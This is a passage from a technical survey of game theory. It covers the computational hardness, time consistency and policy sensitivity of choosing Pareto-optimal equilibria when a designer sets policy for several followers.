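Conitzer and Sandholm's result about Pareto optimality concerns whether a game has an equilibrium that is Pareto optimal among all outcomes, not just among equilibria. No outcome of their game gives the two players more than 2 in total, so an equilibrium worth 1 to each is Pareto optimal. The equilibrium (f, f) is not, because both players would get 1 if they asserted the same thing. The game therefore has such an equilibrium exactly when the formula can be true, so the question is NP-hard.

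For the Pareto rule, the existence question is trivial, since every finite game with randomisation has at least one equilibrium that is Pareto optimal among equilibria. When the formula can't be satisfied, (f, f) is Pareto optimal among equilibria but not among all outcomes, like mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

With three or more players, the stricter question becomes harder still. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (Berthelsen and Hansen, 2020) proves that this question is complete for a class called ∃ℝ, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as any question in it. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024), ∃ℝ contains the questions that can be efficiently restated as whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and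 inequalities. The class includes all of NP and probably more.

The equilibrium conditions involve polynomials because a player's expected payoff depends on the product of the other players' probabilities. With two players, each has only one opponent, so the conditions for a best reply are linear. With three, the conditions are quadratic, and the probabilities in an equilibrium may be irrational, so they can't be written as fractions for others to check. Even when the probabilities are fractions, they may have exponentially many digits.

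Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm showed how to check quickly whether a given profile with rational probabilities is a strong Nash equilibrium, and concluded that deciding whether one exists is in NP. Berthelsen and Hansen found that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a game's only strong equilibria may involve irrational probabilities. They show that this existence problem is also ∃ℝ-complete.

Neither of these results covers the case where equilibria are compared only with other equilibria. A result they credit to Garg and colleagues is closer to the Pareto rule. With three or more players, it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a given payoff. A designer checking whether another equilibrium Pareto-dominates its preferred one faces almost the same problem, with the followers' payoffs in the preferred equilibrium as the targets.

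### Whether approximation helps

Since Zhang's definition already uses near-equilibria, we might hope that a fixed, positive ε makes the problem manageable. With two followers it does help to some extent. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, describe an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta for two players with $n$ actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. It relies on the fact that players can approximate any equilibrium by mixing only a few actions, roughly $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ of them. The algorithm tries all such mixtures, which takes about

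$$n^{\,O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$$

steps. Theorists call this quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows, but only slowly. Researchers have adapted the algorithm to search for near-equilibria with high payoffs.

Quasi-polynomial time is far better than exponential time but still impractical for large games. With 1,000 actions, $n^{\log n}$ (with logarithms to base 2) is about $10^{30}$, and an ε of 0.1 multiplies the exponent by 100. The exponent grows without bound as ε shrinks to zero, so the algorithm can't compute the limit that the Pareto rule requires. It suits a designer who takes a fixed ε as a description of boundedly rational followers.

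Even then, the algorithm doesn't compute quite what the rule requires. According to Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2017), in *Computing Constrained Approximate Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, the adapted algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium whose total payoff is at least as high as that of any ε′-equilibrium with ε′ smaller than ε. It may miss a profile with a higher total payoff that only just qualifies as an ε-equilibrium. Such a profile could affect the result of Zhang's test, which uses the same ε for the equilibrium and the profiles it is compared with.

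An algorithm much faster than $n^{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of actions per player, is unlikely to exist. Deligkas and colleagues (2016) assume the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to decide whether a formula with $m$ true-or-false variables can be satisfied grows exponentially with $m$, even if each clause contains at most three variables. They encode such a formula in a two-player game with roughly $2^{\sqrt m}$ actions per player. For a game of that size, $n^{\log n}$ is about $2^m$, so a much faster algorithm would contradict the conjecture. The bound holds for every ε below 1/8.

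One question they cover is whether some ε-equilibrium gives both players at least a certain payoff. If the formula can be made true, their game has an ε-equilibrium that gives each player 5/8. Otherwise, at least one player gets less than 5/8 in every ε-equilibrium.

Adding one action for each player turns this into Zhang's test. If both players take the extra action, each gets $5/8 - \varepsilon$, and if only one does, both get 0. Taking it together is then an exact equilibrium, and it fails the test if some ε-equilibrium is worth 5/8 to each player. Mixtures that include the extra action can't make it fail, because payoffs total at most 10/8 in the original game and less whenever somebody takes the extra action. So if the conjecture is right, checking whether a known equilibrium is ε-Pareto optimal also takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps in the worst case.

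Most of the other lower bounds from Deligkas and colleagues don't carry over. Their proofs add a pair of actions that gives each player 1, the highest payoff in the game. The equilibrium that is hard to find gives each player only 5/8, so Zhang's test rules it out regardless of whether it exists. These bounds still matter for other designers. For example, a pessimistic designer whose payoff equals follower 1's would need to know whether the 5/8 equilibrium exists.

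Approximation helps less when there are many followers. Deligkas and colleagues (2017) study polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, uses the same strategy in all of them and adds up the payoffs. They show that deciding whether such a game has an ε-equilibrium with at least a given total payoff is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) for every ε from 0 to 1, even if each player has three neighbours and at most three actions.

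At ε = 1 every profile is an ε-equilibrium, because no player can gain more than 1. So part of the difficulty comes from maximising a total over many players. The result still applies to the Pareto rule when the mediator maximises the followers' total payoff, because this mediator has the same value under the rule as under optimism. That value is therefore hard to calculate at any fixed ε.

The problem is easier if the network of neighbours resembles a tree, as in a hierarchy of suppliers. If each player also has few actions, Deligkas and colleagues can search the network branch by branch and find a 1.5ε-equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time. Its total payoff is at most a small multiple of ε below the total at any ε/8-equilibrium.

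### Payoff tables and short descriptions

If each follower chooses a single action and the designer has the complete payoff table, the rule is easy to apply. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2005), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, define a Pareto equilibrium as one for which no other equilibrium in single actions is strictly better for every player. In a finite game without randomisation, Zhang's test sets the same condition once ε is small enough. The designer goes through the table, marks the equilibria and compares each with all the others. This procedure works for the stag hunt and for Glover's contract for two managers.

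The computation is difficult because the payoff table can be enormous. Thirty followers with two actions each have more than a billion action profiles. In practice, however, few followers' payoffs depend on everyone else's actions, so a much shorter description of the game usually exists.

Gottlob and colleagues illustrate this with five friends who each choose between a film and an opera. Frank, for example, cares what Pauline and Robert do, while Mary cares only what Robert does. The full table has 32 rows with five payoffs in each, or 160 numbers. Separate tables that list only the people each friend cares about need 28 numbers in total. The game has four equilibria. All five friends get 2 in two of them and 1 in the other two, so only the first two are Pareto equilibria.

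The designer's task becomes hard again when games have short descriptions. Gottlob and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a game has any equilibrium in which each player chooses a single action is NP-complete, even if each player's payoff depends on the actions of only three others. Checking that a given profile is an equilibrium remains easy, but checking that it is a Pareto equilibrium is coNP-complete, even if it is already known to be an equilibrium.

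In their proof, the players form a logical circuit. Some players set statements to true or false, others report whether parts of a formula are true, and the rest combine these reports until a final player receives the result. In the known equilibrium, the formula is true, everyone reports correctly and everyone gets a payoff of 1. If some other choice of values makes the formula false, there is a second equilibrium in which all the reporting players switch to a third action and everyone gets 2. No player can reach it by switching alone, because the third action gives a reporting player 2 only if its neighbours in the circuit also take it. The first equilibrium is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when the formula is true for all values.

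Applying the rule takes more than one such check. The designer wants to know whether *some* equilibrium that gives it a certain payoff is Pareto-undominated when compared with *every* other equilibrium. Questions of this form belong to the class $\Sigma_2^P$, which contains both NP and coNP. Gottlob and colleagues show that deciding whether a strong Nash equilibrium exists is complete for this class.

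The following construction shows that the Pareto rule is just as hard in games with short descriptions. It uses a formula with two groups of statements, $x$ and $y$. One follower sets each statement to true or false, and two more each choose to accept or object.

- If both object and the formula is false, every follower gets 1.
- If both object and the formula is true, every follower gets −1.
- In all other cases, every follower gets 0.

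For each statement in $x$, the game has two more followers, who have no choice to make. One gets an extra 10 if the statement is true, and the other gets an extra 10 if it is false, so no equilibrium is better for everyone than another with different values of $x$.

It is always an equilibrium for both to accept. It is an equilibrium for both to object only if the formula is false, and everyone then prefers this to accepting with the same $x$. So for a given $x$, accepting is Pareto optimal exactly when the formula is true for every $y$. If the designer gets 1 when both accept and 0 otherwise, its value under the rule is 1 exactly when some $x$ makes the formula true for every $y$. Deciding whether such an $x$ exists is the standard complete problem for $\Sigma_2^P$. The optimistic value is always 1 here, and in games of this kind the decision problem for the optimistic value is always in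 NP.

Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, reports a similar pattern for games that unfold over time. Finding out whether an equilibrium meets a social welfare target takes no more computation than finding one that meets other constraints. The upper bound on computation is higher for Pareto optimality under most of the objectives studied, though this doesn't prove that the problem is harder.

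Gottlob and colleagues can also find a Pareto equilibrium quickly if each player has few neighbours and the network is close to a tree. Their method picks one player and selects an equilibrium that gives that player the highest payoff. No other equilibrium can be better for everyone, because none is better for that player.

The same network structure makes it easy to check whether a given equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. For each follower, the designer can delete every local combination of actions that doesn't give that follower more than it gets in the given equilibrium, then see whether any equilibrium remains. But the rule requires the Pareto-optimal equilibrium the designer likes best, and such a game can have exponentially many equilibria.

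### Choosing the policy as well

The policy has been fixed so far, but a designer also has to compare policies, and there may be infinitely many. Coniglio and colleagues study a leader who has finitely many actions and commits to a probability for each, assuming that everyone has the complete payoff table. In this summary of their results and earlier ones, "no useful approximation" means that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a payoff within any polynomial factor of the best.

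| Followers | Optimistic leader, followers choose single actions | Pessimistic leader, followers choose single actions | Either leader, followers may randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| **Two** | Fast | NP-hard | No useful approximation |
| **Three or more** | Fast | No useful approximation | No useful approximation |

If followers choose single actions, an optimistic leader can go through their action profiles one by one. For each profile, it looks for the probabilities that make the profile an equilibrium and give the leader the highest payoff. A profile is an equilibrium if no follower can gain by deviating. These conditions are linear inequalities, so a standard linear program can find the probabilities.

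A pessimist also has to prevent worse equilibria. To stop a profile from being an equilibrium, it has to choose a deviation and make it profitable. Suppose there are two followers with three actions each and the pessimist wants to eliminate all but one of the nine profiles. Each of the other eight has four possible deviations, so there are 4^8 = 65,536 combinations to consider. This number grows exponentially with the number of profiles.

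A leader that relies on the Pareto rule faces a similar search. It has to eliminate only the equilibria that all the followers prefer to the one it wants. For each rival profile, it can either make some deviation profitable, so that the profile isn't an equilibrium, or make sure that some follower doesn't prefer it. These are again choices among inequalities, so there is little reason to expect the search to be easier in general, though Coniglio and colleagues' proofs don't cover it.

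Finding the best contract for a team can be hard too. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which each agent chooses a set of costly actions, and all the actions together determine the probability that a project succeeds. The principal promises each agent a share of the reward for success, recommends an equilibrium and assumes that the agents comply, so this is the optimistic problem. Ezra and colleagues find that, even with two agents, the difficulty can come entirely from the number of contracts worth considering, entirely from searching through them, or entirely from selecting the principal's best equilibrium under a given contract.

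Selection is easy when actions are complementary, meaning that each action adds more to the probability of success when the agents take other actions too. The procedure starts with every agent taking every action. In each round, the agents drop the actions that aren't worth their cost given what the others do, and the procedure stops when no one wants to drop anything. Every round but the last removes at least one action, so there is at most one more round than there are actions. The result is the largest equilibrium, which includes all the actions in any other. It gives the project the best chance of success of any equilibrium, so the principal prefers it.

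No agent gets more in another equilibrium than in this larger one. Here, an agent could still choose the smaller set of actions it takes in the other equilibrium, and it would get at least as much as it does there because its colleagues now do more. Its actual choice must be at least as good. The principal's favourite equilibrium is therefore Pareto optimal for the agents, and the Pareto rule gives the same value as optimism for every contract of this kind.

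The hardness results for complementary actions therefore also apply to the Pareto rule. Ezra and colleagues show that with two agents there can be exponentially many contracts worth considering. Unless P = NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best contract's value, however small. A designer who knows exactly what each contract is worth under the Pareto rule may therefore still be unable to find a good one quickly.

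When actions are substitutes, selecting an equilibrium can be computationally hard. Ezra and colleagues study a class of problems in which an action adds nothing if other actions already achieve what it would. If the team is small, few contracts are worth considering. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the principal's best equilibrium under a given contract, even with two agents.

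A simpler case shows where the many equilibria come from. Suppose two agents face 50 tasks, either agent can do each task, and doing a task twice is useless. If every task is worth its cost to whoever does it, each of the roughly $10^{15}$ ways to divide the tasks is an equilibrium. The principal may strongly prefer some divisions, for example because certain tasks go well together. But if the agents care only about their costs and about getting everything done, every division is Pareto optimal, because any task that one agent gives up falls to the other. The Pareto test then wouldn't narrow the search.

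Many practical algorithms avoid selection by assuming the followers' game has only one equilibrium. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) improves the leader's policy in small steps, using only the slopes of the leader's and followers' cost functions. It assumes the followers' game is strongly monotone under every policy. Roughly, this means each follower's own action affects its incentives more than the others' actions do, so there is exactly one equilibrium. The stag hunt violates this assumption because each hunter's best choice depends mainly on what the other does.

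## Games over time and small changes of policy

The games in the previous section are hard for a designer because they have many profiles. Two other difficulties appear even in tiny games. If followers act more than once, the Pareto rule can give one forecast when applied to the whole game and another when applied stage by stage. A very small change of policy can also overturn the forecast.

### Working back from the last stage

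Most methods for planning over time rely on the dynamic programming principle. They solve the last stage first, then use its solution to solve the stage before it, and so on back to the start. For example, a traveller who has to change trains can first find the quickest connection to the destination from each possible station, then choose where to change. The quickest connection from a station doesn't depend on how the traveller got there. A plan with this property is time consistent, meaning that someone who follows it never has a reason to revise it.

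When the last stage has several equilibria, it has no single solution to work back from. Feinstein and colleagues prove that the principle still holds for the set value, which contains all the payoffs that followers can get in equilibrium or in the limit of near-equilibria. To work back, we list the equilibrium payoffs that can follow each situation that can arise before the last stage. We then pick one payoff from each list, add it to the payoffs from the earlier stage, and find the equilibria of the resulting one-stage game. Doing this for every possible combination of picks gives the set value of the whole game.

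The choice of equilibrium may have to depend on the whole history, even if the current situation alone determines what the followers can still earn. The theorem also requires that every situation can arise whatever the followers do. This rules out equilibria that rest on empty threats, because the followers might always have to carry out a threat. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover games in which followers observe each other's actions, though the same method works there if we only allow threats that are themselves equilibria.

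### A useful threat

Suppose two followers play the following game twice. They see each other's first action before they choose again, and they care about their total payoff. The actions are to cooperate (C), defect (D) or punish (P).

| | Follower 2: C | Follower 2: D | Follower 2: P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follower 1: C** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Follower 1: D** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Follower 1: P** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

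Without randomisation, a single round has two equilibria, (D, D) and (P, P). Mutual cooperation isn't one, because either follower could get 6 by defecting.

Over two rounds, the followers can do better by agreeing to cooperate in the first round, then to play (D, D) in the second if both cooperated and (P, P) otherwise. A follower who keeps to the agreement gets 5 + 3 = 8, while one who defects in the first round gets 6 + 1 = 7. The threat to play (P, P) is credible in the usual sense, because (P, P) is an equilibrium of the second round.

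The list method finds this agreement. The list for the second round is (3, 3) and (1, 1). If we add 3 to both payoffs after mutual cooperation and 1 after everything else, the first round becomes this game:

| | Follower 2: C | Follower 2: D | Follower 2: P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follower 1: C** | 8, 8 | 1, 7 | 1, 1 |
| **Follower 1: D** | 7, 1 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Follower 1: P** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

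Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. The first round has nine possible outcomes, with two entries to choose from after each, so we could fill in the table in 512 ways. These give four possible results for the whole game, with both followers getting 2, 4, 6 or 8. Both like 8 best, so applying the Pareto rule to the whole game leaves only that result.

Suppose the designer starts by applying the rule to the second round. Both followers prefer (D, D) to (P, P), so the rule keeps only (D, D), with payoffs (3, 3). Each follower then gets 3 in the second round whatever happened in the first, so defecting against a cooperator in the first round yields 9 in total, instead of 8 for cooperating. In the best remaining equilibrium, both followers defect twice and get only 6 each.

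Feinstein and colleagues show that the dynamic programming principle fails in both directions once play is restricted to Pareto-optimal equilibria. In their example, the Pareto-optimal agreement for the whole game includes a second round that is not Pareto optimal, and combining Pareto-optimal rounds gives a result that could be improved for both followers. A designer therefore can't save work by discarding dominated equilibria at each stage, because the threat of playing them may sustain a better agreement.

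Zhang's formula predicts 8 because it compares complete plans from the start. But the rule's usual justification is that followers can talk, and here they can also talk in the second round. Suppose follower 1 has defected. The agreement now calls for (P, P), which is worth 1 to each follower. Follower 1 can instead propose (D, D), which is worth 3 to each and which neither would gain by breaking. If follower 2 is likely to accept, the threat of (P, P) deters neither follower, so both defect from the start and end up worse off than if they could not talk later.

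A designer who receives a tenth of the followers' total earnings expects 1.6 under the first forecast and 1.2 under the second, although the rule and the game are the same.

### A planner who changes its mind

The followers never have to carry out the threat if they both keep to the agreement. This changes when they can't see exactly what happened. Suppose they don't see each other's actions, only whether the first round went well or badly. It goes badly 10% of the time if both cooperate and 90% of the time otherwise. They agree to play (D, D) after a good result and (P, P) after a bad one. Cooperating is then worth

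$$5 + 0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 7.8,$$

and defecting alone is worth $6 + 0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1 = 7.2$. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, and it still beats the 6 that each follower gets without punishments. But the followers now have to punish each other one time in ten, when each is confident that the other did nothing wrong.

Feinstein and colleagues discuss a central planner who chooses among the players' equilibria. They find that the planner's problem is time inconsistent, meaning that the equilibrium chosen at the start may not be the one the planner would choose later. A planner who wants the highest total payoff would recommend the agreement worth 7.8, but after a bad result would want to recommend (D, D). If the followers expect this, they won't cooperate at the start.

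The difficulty therefore affects even a benevolent mediator, whose favourite equilibrium is always Pareto optimal for the followers at the moment of choosing. The mediator can find the best agreement by working backwards with the complete lists and choosing only once, at the start, but it then has to stick to that choice. Committing to a policy doesn't ensure that it will, because the policy fixes the payments but not the mediator's recommendation.

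### Agreements that survive renegotiation

Economists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the players never all want to replace the rest of it. When a game has a last round, economists can define this by working backwards from that round, as in the calculation that gave 6. A game without a fixed last round has no such starting point. For these games, Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray, and separately Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, proposed comparing the continuations within a single agreement in papers published in 1989. An agreement fails their basic test if it ever prescribes a continuation that is worse for every player than one it prescribes in other circumstances.

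The repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows how the test works. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. After each round, they meet again with probability 0.6. If they agree to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for good, each expects a total of 7.5 at the start but only 5 after a defection. Both would then rather start over, so the agreement fails the test.

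A different punishment passes, in which a player who defects has to cooperate in the next round while the other player defects. Both then go back to cooperating.

| Situation | Player who has to make amends | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| **One player makes amends** | 1 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 5.5 | 4 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 8.5 |

The injured player gains from the punishment and so has no reason to waive it. The punishment also deters defection, because defecting is worth 4 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 7.3 and continuing to cooperate is worth 7.5. A player who owes a round of cooperation prefers to cooperate immediately, which is worth 5.5, because refusing and owing the round again is worth 2 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 5.3.

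So a designer who expects followers to talk throughout the game should check whether they can punish a defector in a way that benefits someone else in the group, rather than assume that they will fail to cooperate. In the two-round game they can't, because the only available punishment hurts both followers equally.

### Policies on the edge

The second difficulty can arise in a game with only one round. In the earlier example, the trader builds a smokehouse and earns 8 if the hunters go after stag and 0 if they go after hare. If the trader can also charge each hunter a tax of $t$ when both hunt stag, then stag is worth $4 - t$ to each hunter, and hare is still worth 3.

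If $t$ is at most 1, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and the hare equilibrium doesn't Pareto-dominate it, so the smokehouse is worth 8 under the Pareto rule. If $t$ is even slightly above 1, a hunter does better by abandoning the stag hunt while the other stays. The only equilibrium left is for both to hunt hare, and the smokehouse's value falls to 0.

A trader that keeps the tax earns $8 + 2t$ when the hunters go after stag. A hunter who is unsure what the other will do should hunt stag only if the other will do so with probability at least $3/(4 - t)$.

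| Tax per hunter | Hunter's payoff when both hunt stag | How sure of the other a hunter must be | Trader's value under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 75% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 86% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 97% | 9.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 10 |
| 1.01 | 2.99 | Not even certainty is enough | 0 |

The best policy is a tax of exactly 1, at which the hunters gain nothing by hunting stag together and either loses 3 if the other doesn't turn up. A trader who maximises its value under the rule therefore chooses the policy for which the forecast is least believable. This will often happen when a designer's interests conflict with the followers', because the designer gains by taking more until the followers are about to leave.

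The edge is also risky if the trader doesn't know the hunters' payoffs exactly. Suppose a shared stag is worth between 3.9 and 4.1 to each hunter before tax, with every value equally likely. A tax of 1 fails half the time, so the trader expects 5. A tax of 0.9 always works and brings in 9.8. Even if the hunters always behave as the rule predicts, the trader nearly doubles the expected payoff by giving up 0.2 of the apparent maximum.

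At a tax of 1, the optimistic value drops too, since stag stops being an equilibrium. Other jumps come from the Pareto test alone. Suppose there is no tax, but a furriers' guild pays each hunter $s$ if both hunt hare. A hunter who switches to hare while the other hunts stag still drops from 4 to 3, so stag remains an equilibrium for any $s$, and an optimistic trader still expects 8 from the smokehouse. Under the Pareto rule, the value falls from 8 to 0 as soon as $s$ exceeds 1, yet the hunters would hardly notice whether a joint hare hunt paid each of them 3.99 or 4.01. A trader who instead estimates the probability of stag would lower that estimate gradually as $s$ rises.

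The trader's payoff jumps at both edges, but the hunters' payoffs don't. When $s$ passes 1, the hunters' equilibrium payoffs are still 4 and $3 + s$, and when the tax passes 1, the equilibrium that disappears gives them the same payoffs as the one that remains. A designer with interests of its own therefore can't rely much on results about the stability of the followers' payoffs.

### What near-equilibria repair

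Near-equilibria solve part of this problem. If the payments under two policies never differ by more than δ, every ε-equilibrium under one is an (ε + 2δ)-equilibrium under the other, because a follower's payoffs from staying and from deviating each change by at most δ. A small error in the policy therefore increases what a follower can gain by deviating at most slightly.

Exact equilibria don't have this property. In an earlier example, two followers each pick a number below 1 and both receive the product, and the only exact equilibrium is for both to pick 0. If each follower also gets a bonus of 0.01 for picking exactly 0.99, then both picking 0.99 is an exact equilibrium, because each gets 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901 and would get less than 0.99 by switching to another number. With smaller bonuses for numbers closer to 1, the followers' payoffs at such equilibria approach 1. But with no bonus,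 the only exact equilibrium gives them 0, while the set value still contains the limit, (1, 1).

Zhang uses the same reasoning for a mediator who maximises a weighted sum of the followers' payoffs. He considers a sequence of sets of available policies that approaches a limiting set. He proves that, if the limiting set is compact, the mediator can do at least as well with it as in the limit along the sequence. This means that if the mediator can reach some result with arbitrarily small budgets, it can also reach that result with no budget. The mediator's value may still jump at a positive budget, even a small one, so Zhang calls the stability of the set value "not uniform".

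His theorem doesn't extend to the Pareto rule when the designer has its own interests. The proof shows that the limiting policy keeps the near-equilibria of the policies that approach it. Extra near-equilibria can only help a mediator who picks the best of them, but under the Pareto rule they can also eliminate the designer's favourite.

Suppose a hunter who goes after hare while the other hunts stag gets 4 instead of 3, because nobody else is chasing the hares. Without a tax, hunting stag together is still an equilibrium, since neither hunter gains by switching, and it dominates hunting hare together. A trader with a fur workshop, who earns 1 from stag and 10 from hare, has a value of 1 under the rule. If the trader taxes joint stag hunts by 0.001 per hunter, each hunter gains by switching to hare, so the stag equilibrium disappears and the trader's value rises to 10. Any tax above zero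 has this effect, however small.

A fixed, positive ε moves such jumps without removing them. If the hunters ignore gains of up to 0.01, this trader needs a tax of just over 0.01. In the smokehouse example, a fixed ε moves the jump from a tax of 1 to 1 + ε.

The order in which the policy error and ε shrink also matters. At a tax of 1.001, stag passes the test if ε is 0.01 and fails if ε is 0.0001. Letting the policy error go to zero before ε recovers the set value of the intended policy, and Feinstein and colleagues use this order in their stability result. A designer faces the opposite order. It has already set a slightly wrong tax, and the Pareto rule then assumes that the followers respond to differences of any size.

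### Describing the whole set value in continuous time

In many models of contracts and regulation, followers can adjust their actions continuously while random events change the situation. Feinstein and colleagues prove that the dynamic programming principle for the set value also holds in this setting. There are also two ways to describe the set value without listing equilibria.

One is a duality method of Feinstein and colleagues, which turns the search for equilibria into a problem with a single decision-maker. The idea is easiest to see in a one-shot game. Choose some payoffs $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ as a target and calculate

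$$W(y) = \inf_{a}\ \sum_{i} \Big( |y_i - J_i(a)| + G_i(a) \Big),$$

where $G_i(a)$ is the most that follower $i$ could gain by deviating alone from $a$. The first term measures how far the profile misses the target, and the second measures how far it is from being an equilibrium. $W(y)$ is zero exactly when some near-equilibria give payoffs as close to $y$ as we like, which is the definition of the set value. In the stag hunt, $W$ is 0 at (4, 4) and (3, 3). At (3.5, 3.5) it is 1, because the closest either equilibrium comes is half a unit away for each hunter.

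In a game over time, the penalty $W$ also depends on the date and the current situation, and the target changes as events unfold. Since one decision-maker minimises the penalty, standard theory gives a partial differential equation for it. The set value is the set of targets at which the solution is zero, called the solution's nodal set. But the equation has one extra dimension for each follower. A grid with 100 target payoffs per follower has 10,000 points for two followers and $10^{20}$ for ten, at every date and in every situation.

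The other approach, by Qiao and Zhang (2024), in *Set Values of Dynamic Nonzero Sum Games and Set Valued Hamiltonians*, starts from the choice that followers face at a single moment. A state $X$, such as the value of a firm, moves randomly, and the followers' actions push it up or down at a rate $b$. Follower $i$ earns $f_i$ at each moment and a final payment $g_i$ that depends on where $X$ ends up. At each moment, the followers are in effect playing a one-shot game with payoffs

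$$h_i = f_i + b \cdot z_i.$$

Both $f_i$ and $b$ depend on the date, the current state and everyone's actions, and $z_i$ measures how much follower $i$'s future payoff rises when the state rises a little. The first term is the payoff that the actions give follower $i$ now, and the second is what they add to the follower's future payoff. Qiao and Zhang call the set value of this one-shot game the set-valued Hamiltonian.

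We can then build the payoffs of the whole game from those of the one-shot games. A selector $H$ chooses one entry of the Hamiltonian at each moment. Starting from the final payments, we work back with the equation

$$Y^i_t = g_i(X_T) + \int_t^T H_i(s, X, Z_s)\, ds - \int_t^T Z^i_s \cdot dB_s,$$

in which $Y^i_t$ is follower $i$'s expected payoff from time $t$ on, and $Z^i_s$ plays the role of $z_i$. The last term offsets the effect of later chance events $B$, so that $Y^i_t$ depends only on what has happened by time $t$. If the Hamiltonian consists of suitably smooth selectors, Qiao and Zhang prove that the starting values $Y_0$ from all such selectors, together with their limits, make up the set value. If the Hamiltonian is merely continuous, they have to use approximate selectors and take a limit.

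With one follower, the Hamiltonian has a single entry, and the result reduces to the standard equation for one decision-maker. When the Hamiltonian has several entries, the game becomes a control problem in which the control is the selector. The selector generally has to depend on the whole path of the state, for the same reason the followers in the two-round game needed to remember the first round. It is an open question whether selectors that depend only on the current state could produce the same set of starting values.

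The continuity requirement excludes some very simple teams. Suppose two partners each choose to work or idle. Working costs 1, and the value of their firm rises only if both work. Partner 2 gains 5 from the rise. If partner 1 gains exactly 1, both working is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, with payoffs of 0 and 4. If partner 1 gains 0.99, the only equilibrium is for both to idle, with payoffs of 0 and 0. The Hamiltonian therefore jumps, and the theorem doesn't apply. Qiao and Zhang acknowledge that continuity is "not a trivial requirement" and would like to relax it.

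### Why the Pareto part is still missing

Both methods describe all the followers' equilibrium payoffs. To find the Pareto-optimal ones, we have to calculate the complete set at the starting date and then remove the dominated payoffs. We can't shorten the calculation by keeping only the Pareto-optimal entries of the Hamiltonian, because the partners may need the threat of idling to sustain an arrangement that both prefer.

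Even the complete set doesn't give the designer's value, since it contains only the followers' payoffs. If the designer is added to the game as an extra player with nothing to choose, the set value also shows which designer payoffs go with which follower payoffs. Among the entries that no other entry beats for every follower, the highest designer payoff is an upper limit on the policy's value under the rule. The actual value can be lower because a profile can fail the test at some ε even though its limiting payoffs pass, as in the earlier example where the designer's value alternated between 1 and 0.

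But adding the designer makes the continuity requirement harder to meet. In the taxed stag hunt, the hunters' equilibrium payoffs change smoothly when the tax passes 1. At the same point, the equilibrium that gives the trader 10 disappears, leaving one that gives the trader 0, so the set of equilibrium payoffs jumps once the trader's are included. If the tax depended on a state that changes over time, the hunters' Hamiltonian could be continuous at that point, but the enlarged Hamiltonian, which includes the trader, could not.

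The designer also has to repeat the calculation for every policy it considers. Because the value can jump, the results for two policies may not help predict the value of a policy between them. A method that improves the policy in small steps can raise the value for many steps and then lose all of that gain in the next one, with no earlier sign of the drop.

Zhang describes the ε-Pareto optimal equilibria as "in general hard to characterize" and offers no method for finding them. He thinks the designer's problem under his rule may be even harder than the optimistic and pessimistic ones. In continuous time, he leaves for future research even the problem of a mediator who wants to maximize a weighted sum of the followers' payoffs, although the Pareto test would not rule out any equilibrium this mediator would choose.

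## Planning for the worst equilibrium, or paying to change the game

A designer may doubt that its followers will leave an equilibrium they all dislike, or may be unable to identify such equilibria. In either case, it can plan for the equilibrium it likes least, or change what the followers earn or know until the bad equilibria disappear.

### The robust leader

Li and colleagues call a designer who plans for the worst a robust leader. This designer finds its lowest payoff at any ε-equilibrium under each policy, then picks the policy for which that payoff is highest. Its value is the limit as ε shrinks:

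$$V_0 \;=\; \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\ \sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{a \in \mathcal{E}_\varepsilon(\pi)} J_P(\pi, a).$$

A designer who looked only at exact equilibria could be badly overconfident. In the earlier example where two followers both receive the product $p$ of their numbers, this designer would choose 2 and think 4 was guaranteed. The robust leader also allows for near-equilibria with $p$ close to 1, so its best choice is 1 and its value is at most 1.

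| Designer's choice | Payoff if $p$ is 0 | Payoff if $p$ is close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4 | About 0 |
| **1** | 3 | About 1 |

The designer gives up little by being cautious here. The robust choice earns it 1 less if the followers play the exact equilibrium and 1 more if $p$ is close to 1, so it is better whenever the second case is at least as likely as the first. The trader in the stag hunt gives up much more by being cautious. A pessimistic trader builds the general store and, if the hunters go after stag, earns 4 instead of the 8 the smokehouse would have earned.

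The robust leader's value is a limit, so there may be no policy that attains it. The designer can find a nearly optimal policy for each ε. But Li and colleagues note that these policies need not converge as ε shrinks, even though their guaranteed payoffs converge.

### A fine instead of an equilibrium condition

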